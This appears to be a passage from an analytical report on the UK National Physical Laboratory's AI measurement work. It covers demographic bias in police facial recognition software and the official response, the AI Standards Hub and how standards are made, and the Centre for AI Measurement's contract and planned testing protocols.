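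Outside that range, results differed between groups. At 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the variation across the six combinations of ethnicity and gender was not significant (p = 0.068). At 7,727, the software found 95.3% of the Black men in the database and 90.2% of the Black women, a significant difference.

Idemia's algorithm is clearly better than Cognitec's on these pictures. But its perfect score also means the test is too easy to show where the algorithm starts to fail. With 19 million images instead of 180,000, some false match would probably score above 3,051, and blurred pictures would lower some true matches' scores below 3,981. The safe range between those scores might shrink or disappear.

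The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test carefully stated that some settings showed no significant demographic variation. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was describing the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is a broader claim than NPL's test supports.

### How police and government responded

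Police chiefs learned of the bias in Cognitec's software in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the decision, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

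That fall is much larger than NPL's test would predict if most of the possible matches were correct. With the volunteers' pictures, even raising the setting from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8% of the true matches, yet police lost three-quarters of their results. Most of those results may have been false, or real police images may score so much lower than the volunteers' that the stricter setting threw out many genuine leads. The forces' complaint would be justified under the second explanation but not the first, and the published figures don't show which is correct. A test using real CCTV images of people whose identity is known could show this.

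Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told the journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The NPCC's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

The Home Office published NPL's results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the problem. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups. The Home Office and the NPCC would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In NPL's test, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at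 least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular engagement with the Home Office and police. NPL's independence from vendors did little to help the regulator while NPL's customer held the results.

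The Home Office said forces had reissued their training and guidance, and it asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine how forces used retrospective searches. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted without enough corroboration. In a few cases, officers' reliance on the results led to inappropriate action. Users had also searched with blurred images and pictures showing several faces.

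These findings concern the parts of the process that NPL's test left out. The Home Office had relied on human review to contain the algorithm's errors, and inspectors found that the review did not always happen properly. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, quotes the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That would be about 216,000 searches, but the post gives no figure for how many of the matches were right.

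The replacement algorithm is running late. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational testing early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the algorithm to be in use that year. In November 2026 it said forces would be able to roll the algorithm out "from next year".

The government also plans to change the law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statutory framework and an independent oversight body that could enforce standards. The Home Office says it will make clear that police technologies need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. It has not yet said how large a difference between groups a system could show and still pass.

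## The AI Standards Hub and the Centre for AI Measurement

When NPL tested police facial recognition software, it could follow an international standard for testing biometric systems. Most other kinds of AI system have no standard this specific. NPL is trying to fill this gap through two bodies. The AI Standards Hub, a partnership with two other organisations, helps people find, use and contribute to standards. The Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL leads, develops test methods that could later become part of standards.

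### What the Hub does

The UK government announced a pilot of the Hub in January 2022, as part of its National AI Strategy. It chose the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to lead the work, with support from BSI and NPL. According to the government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the main aim was to increase the UK's contribution to global AI standards.

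The Hub opened on 12 October 2022, and the pilot ran until March 2023. DSIT provided about £1.3 million and commissioned a consultancy, Oxford Information Labs, to evaluate the pilot. According to *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), the Turing Institute coordinated the project and contributed research on AI and its effects on society, BSI supplied its knowledge of how committees write standards, and NPL supplied its expertise in measurement. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* quotes NPL's Sundeep Bhandari, who said the Hub would help the laboratory's researchers take their work "from the lab to market".

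*Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (Smith, 2022) lists four lines of work: training, research, a community with online forums and live events, and an "observatory" of standards and policy documents. The standards database is the main part of the observatory. Before the launch, the partners held workshops with more than 140 people. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, participants found it hard to learn which standards existed and which applied to them.

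The AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database* had 346 entries at the end of the pilot and now has more than 500. Users can filter them by subject or issuing body and follow a draft as it develops. Some entries, such as a draft on how smart cities can respond to public health emergencies, have little to do with whether an AI system works. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has since set up the larger *AI Standards Exchange Database*, with the Hub as one of its partners. It covers more than 870 standards and technical publications.

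During the pilot the Hub also produced seven online training modules and held 13 events, including a workshop on measurement uncertainty. Its forum for regulators grew from 21 to 71 participants, who came from 25 regulatory bodies. The Hub's second Global Summit took place in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026. The Hub organised it with partners including the OECD and the UN human rights office, and speakers came from the main international and European standards bodies (AI Standards Hub, 2026). People needed an invitation to attend in person, but anyone could watch online.

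### From a test method to a published standard

Committees write standards, not the Hub, and anyone who wants to change a standard has to persuade a committee. In the UK, BSI runs the AI committee ART/1. The international committee, SC 42, belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. BSI represents the UK at the international and European levels.

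One of the checks from NPL's research on uncertainty counts how often a model's 95% intervals contain the true value. A standard for this check would have to state how to choose the test cases, how many to use, which groups to check separately and how to report the result, clearly enough for a laboratory with no connection to NPL to follow.

NPL's experts would first take the idea to BSI's committee. If the committee supported it, BSI could propose the project to SC 42, where national standards bodies vote on new work and several of them must offer experts. A working group would write a draft, and the national bodies would send comments until they broadly agreed on the text. ISO and IEC would then circulate a Draft International Standard for a 12-week vote. It would pass if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that voted supported it and no more than a quarter of all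 votes were against. After any final changes and a further vote if necessary, ISO and IEC would publish the standard, and BSI could adopt it as a British Standard. The process usually takes about three years.

ISO/IEC 42007, a draft at the voting stage in 2026, gives guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) said on its page *International Standards on AI* that readers could comment through their national standards bodies until 3 November. A British company would have had to send any objection to BSI, and might never have heard of the draft without a service like the Hub's.

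AI products change faster than this process. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, reported after the Glasgow summit that ISO was still in the early stages of planning guidance on AI agents, although companies were already adopting them. Pratt suggests standardising how testers carry out a rigorous evaluation, because such a standard would go out of date more slowly than one that prescribes particular tests.

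A consensus also depends on who takes part. Committee members are usually unpaid, so large companies can take part more easily than small firms or charities. People DSIT interviewed for the pilot evaluation called the system "impenetrable" to newcomers and "excessively political". One complained that standards organisations offered no introduction to their "very boring documents". Regulators said they lacked the time and understanding to influence standards.

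### The Hub's results so far

The Hub set out to bring in small firms, charities and others who find this system difficult. DSIT surveyed the Hub's users near the end of the pilot. Of the 25 people who answered the question, 17 thought the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards, and three disagreed. But the evaluators counted any score from 6 to 10 as agreement, so some of the 17 may have agreed only weakly. Only 29 of the Hub's 869 account holders responded to the survey, and Taylor and colleagues warn that people who had lost interest were less likely to reply.

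Interviewees were also positive, especially about the training and the database, but most said they couldn't judge whether the Hub had affected the adoption of standards. During the pilot, the Hub recommended that its users comment on four draft standards, and its database sent 793 clicks to the BSI website that hosts the drafts. The clicks show some interest, but not how many users commented, and committees reject many comments. Better evidence would be the number of Hub users who joined a committee, or a published standard whose text changed because of something they wrote.

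DSIT later commissioned Europe Economics to evaluate the Hub's work from April 2023 to March 2025. The contract, worth up to £50,000, ran until February 2026. The evaluation's findings do not appear to be public.

The Hub's current level of funding is also unclear. At the end of the pilot, DSIT wanted it to find other funders and avoid relying on government, while the partners wanted DSIT to keep contributing. DSIT still supports the Hub. The Hub's newsletter came out every two weeks during the pilot, but its *Newsletters* page lists only six issues between February 2025 and June 2026. Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing Institute, has moved to the London School of Economics.

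### The Centre's contract

The Centre for AI Measurement has more secure funding. NPL announced it on 29 January 2026, eight days after signing a contract with DSIT. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about £2.6 million a year, or 1.3% of NPL's revenue in 2025. The contract has four tasks:

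- Set up a centre that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing AI.
- Research good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable AI systems.
- Help companies develop and check new assurance products and services.
- Share knowledge among assurance providers, measurement scientists and international partners.

NPL's strongest evidence so far comes from systems that do one task with a definite right answer, such as facial recognition software. The focus on highly capable systems moves NPL away from systems of this kind.

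DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, citing technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives. This is plausible if the work requires a national metrology institute, since no other British organisation has NPL's combination of measurement standards and AI research. But universities and private companies also test AI, and DSIT gave no detail in the notice about why none of them could have done the work. DSIT also owned the laboratory it was buying from. It recorded that it had carried out a conflicts assessment, but did not include the assessment in the notice.

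The published performance targets are low. Each year, NPL must produce at least three research outputs and deliver at least three events or other external engagements. Over the whole programme, it must also take part in at least three collaborative projects or industry events and hold about three training or outreach events. NPL's researchers published at least three papers and reports on trustworthy AI in 2025, before the Centre existed, so NPL could meet the research target without increasing its output. The targets also measure only quantity, so NPL could meet them all without producing a test that anyone outside the laboratory uses.

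### Its place in the government's plans

The Centre is part of a wider effort to develop the AI assurance industry. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1 billion. Independent providers, who check other organisations' systems, made up a fairly small part of the market. DSIT acknowledged that the quality of the available goods and services was unclear. Some organisations issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none of them had UKAS accreditation.

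DSIT considered certifying the methods that assurance companies use, or accrediting the companies themselves, but concluded that the market was not ready. There were too few suitable standards, and certifying a method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. DSIT chose to start with the people who do assurance work. In June 2026 a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing, began developing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for them. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products.

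UKAS has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how a company manages its AI. A certified company could still sell a model that is often wrong, so buyers would need performance tests as well.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, due to open for applications in spring 2026. It had not opened by September, when techUK's *One year on* (2026) advertised a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". NPL calls the Centre a cornerstone of the fund, but it is unclear how the two budgets are related. If the Centre's £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million, only £0.5 million remains for others, unless the Centre passes money on. It may do so, since NPL promised information about future funding to people attending the Centre's launch.

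The AI Security Institute, a much larger government body, also tests AI. According to the roadmap, the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, while the assurance market has to cover everyone who builds, sells or uses AI. For example, the institute might study whether a new model could help someone launch a cyberattack, while an NPL method might help a hospital check the same model's summaries of patients' letters.

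The two remits still overlap. Under its contract, the Centre is to focus on highly capable systems, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes technical standards among the institute's tasks. That October announcement also included an additional £120 million for the institute, more than 11 times the value of the Centre's contract. NPL would gain little by competing with the institute, which has the resources to study the most advanced models. NPL could contribute its knowledge of uncertainty and of how to make results comparable between laboratories. techUK's *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* describes NPL and the institute as jointly anchoring the measurement work under the roadmap.

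### Measurement protocols

In September 2026, five months into the contract, the Centre opened a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October. According to Crick, the answers will help determine which testing problems the Centre takes on first. NPL asked about gaps in testing, what stood in the way of closing them, and where public support would help. Crick noticed that the form had no separate category for media, the creative industries, sport or culture, so people in those fields had to choose "Other".

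NPL scheduled the Centre's official launch for 10 November. The programme included two short talks on measurement protocols, by James Adams, who works on NPL's facial recognition tests, and Paul Duncan, who leads its informatics group. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, a page written before the event, does not describe the protocols, but the title of Adams's talk contrasts them with frameworks. A protocol would set out the exact steps for testers to follow, whereas a framework such as NIST's lists issues for developers to consider.

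For example, suppose two assurance companies test the same tool for summarising hospital letters. One finds serious errors in 4% of the summaries and the other in 9%. They may have used different letters, different versions of the tool or different definitions of a serious error. A protocol would settle these choices beforehand. It would also require each company to state its uncertainty, because results from small samples vary a lot. If each company checked 100 summaries, their results would differ by at least this much about one time in five, even if the true error rate was the same for both.

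NPL could test a protocol by giving several laboratories the same fixed version of a system, as national institutes already do with physical objects. If the laboratories followed the instructions and still disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties, the protocol would need more work. But agreement would not prove that the protocol measured the right thing, because every laboratory could correctly count the wrong drug doses in a set of summaries and overlook summaries that left out an allergy.

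### Who would use them?

If assurance companies adopted the protocols, buyers could compare their results, and a company that did careful work could more easily show that it had. BSI, which already sells a service for testing algorithms and datasets, would be an obvious user. DSIT put off certification because there weren't enough agreed methods, and good protocols could also supply some of them.

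But nobody has to use them, so an AI supplier that did badly under NPL's protocol could choose an assurance company with an easier test. Demand for outside checks is also weak. At a workshop that NPL and Partnership on AI held in Glasgow, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. When asked what would increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation. Attendees may want more assurance than the companies that would have to pay for it, but they are also well placed to know whether customers are asking for it.

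techUK, the technology industry's trade association, is more optimistic. It says demand is accelerating because investors, insurers and buyers increasingly ask for evidence about AI systems. The two accounts are compatible if demand is growing from a low level, but techUK gives no figures for the growth.

If NPL published a protocol in 2027 and immediately proposed it as an international standard, the usual three-year process would finish in 2030, when the Centre's contract ends. Public buyers such as hospital trusts and police forces could act sooner by requiring bidders to report their results under an NPL protocol. This would make the protocol compulsory for those suppliers without a new law or a finished standard.
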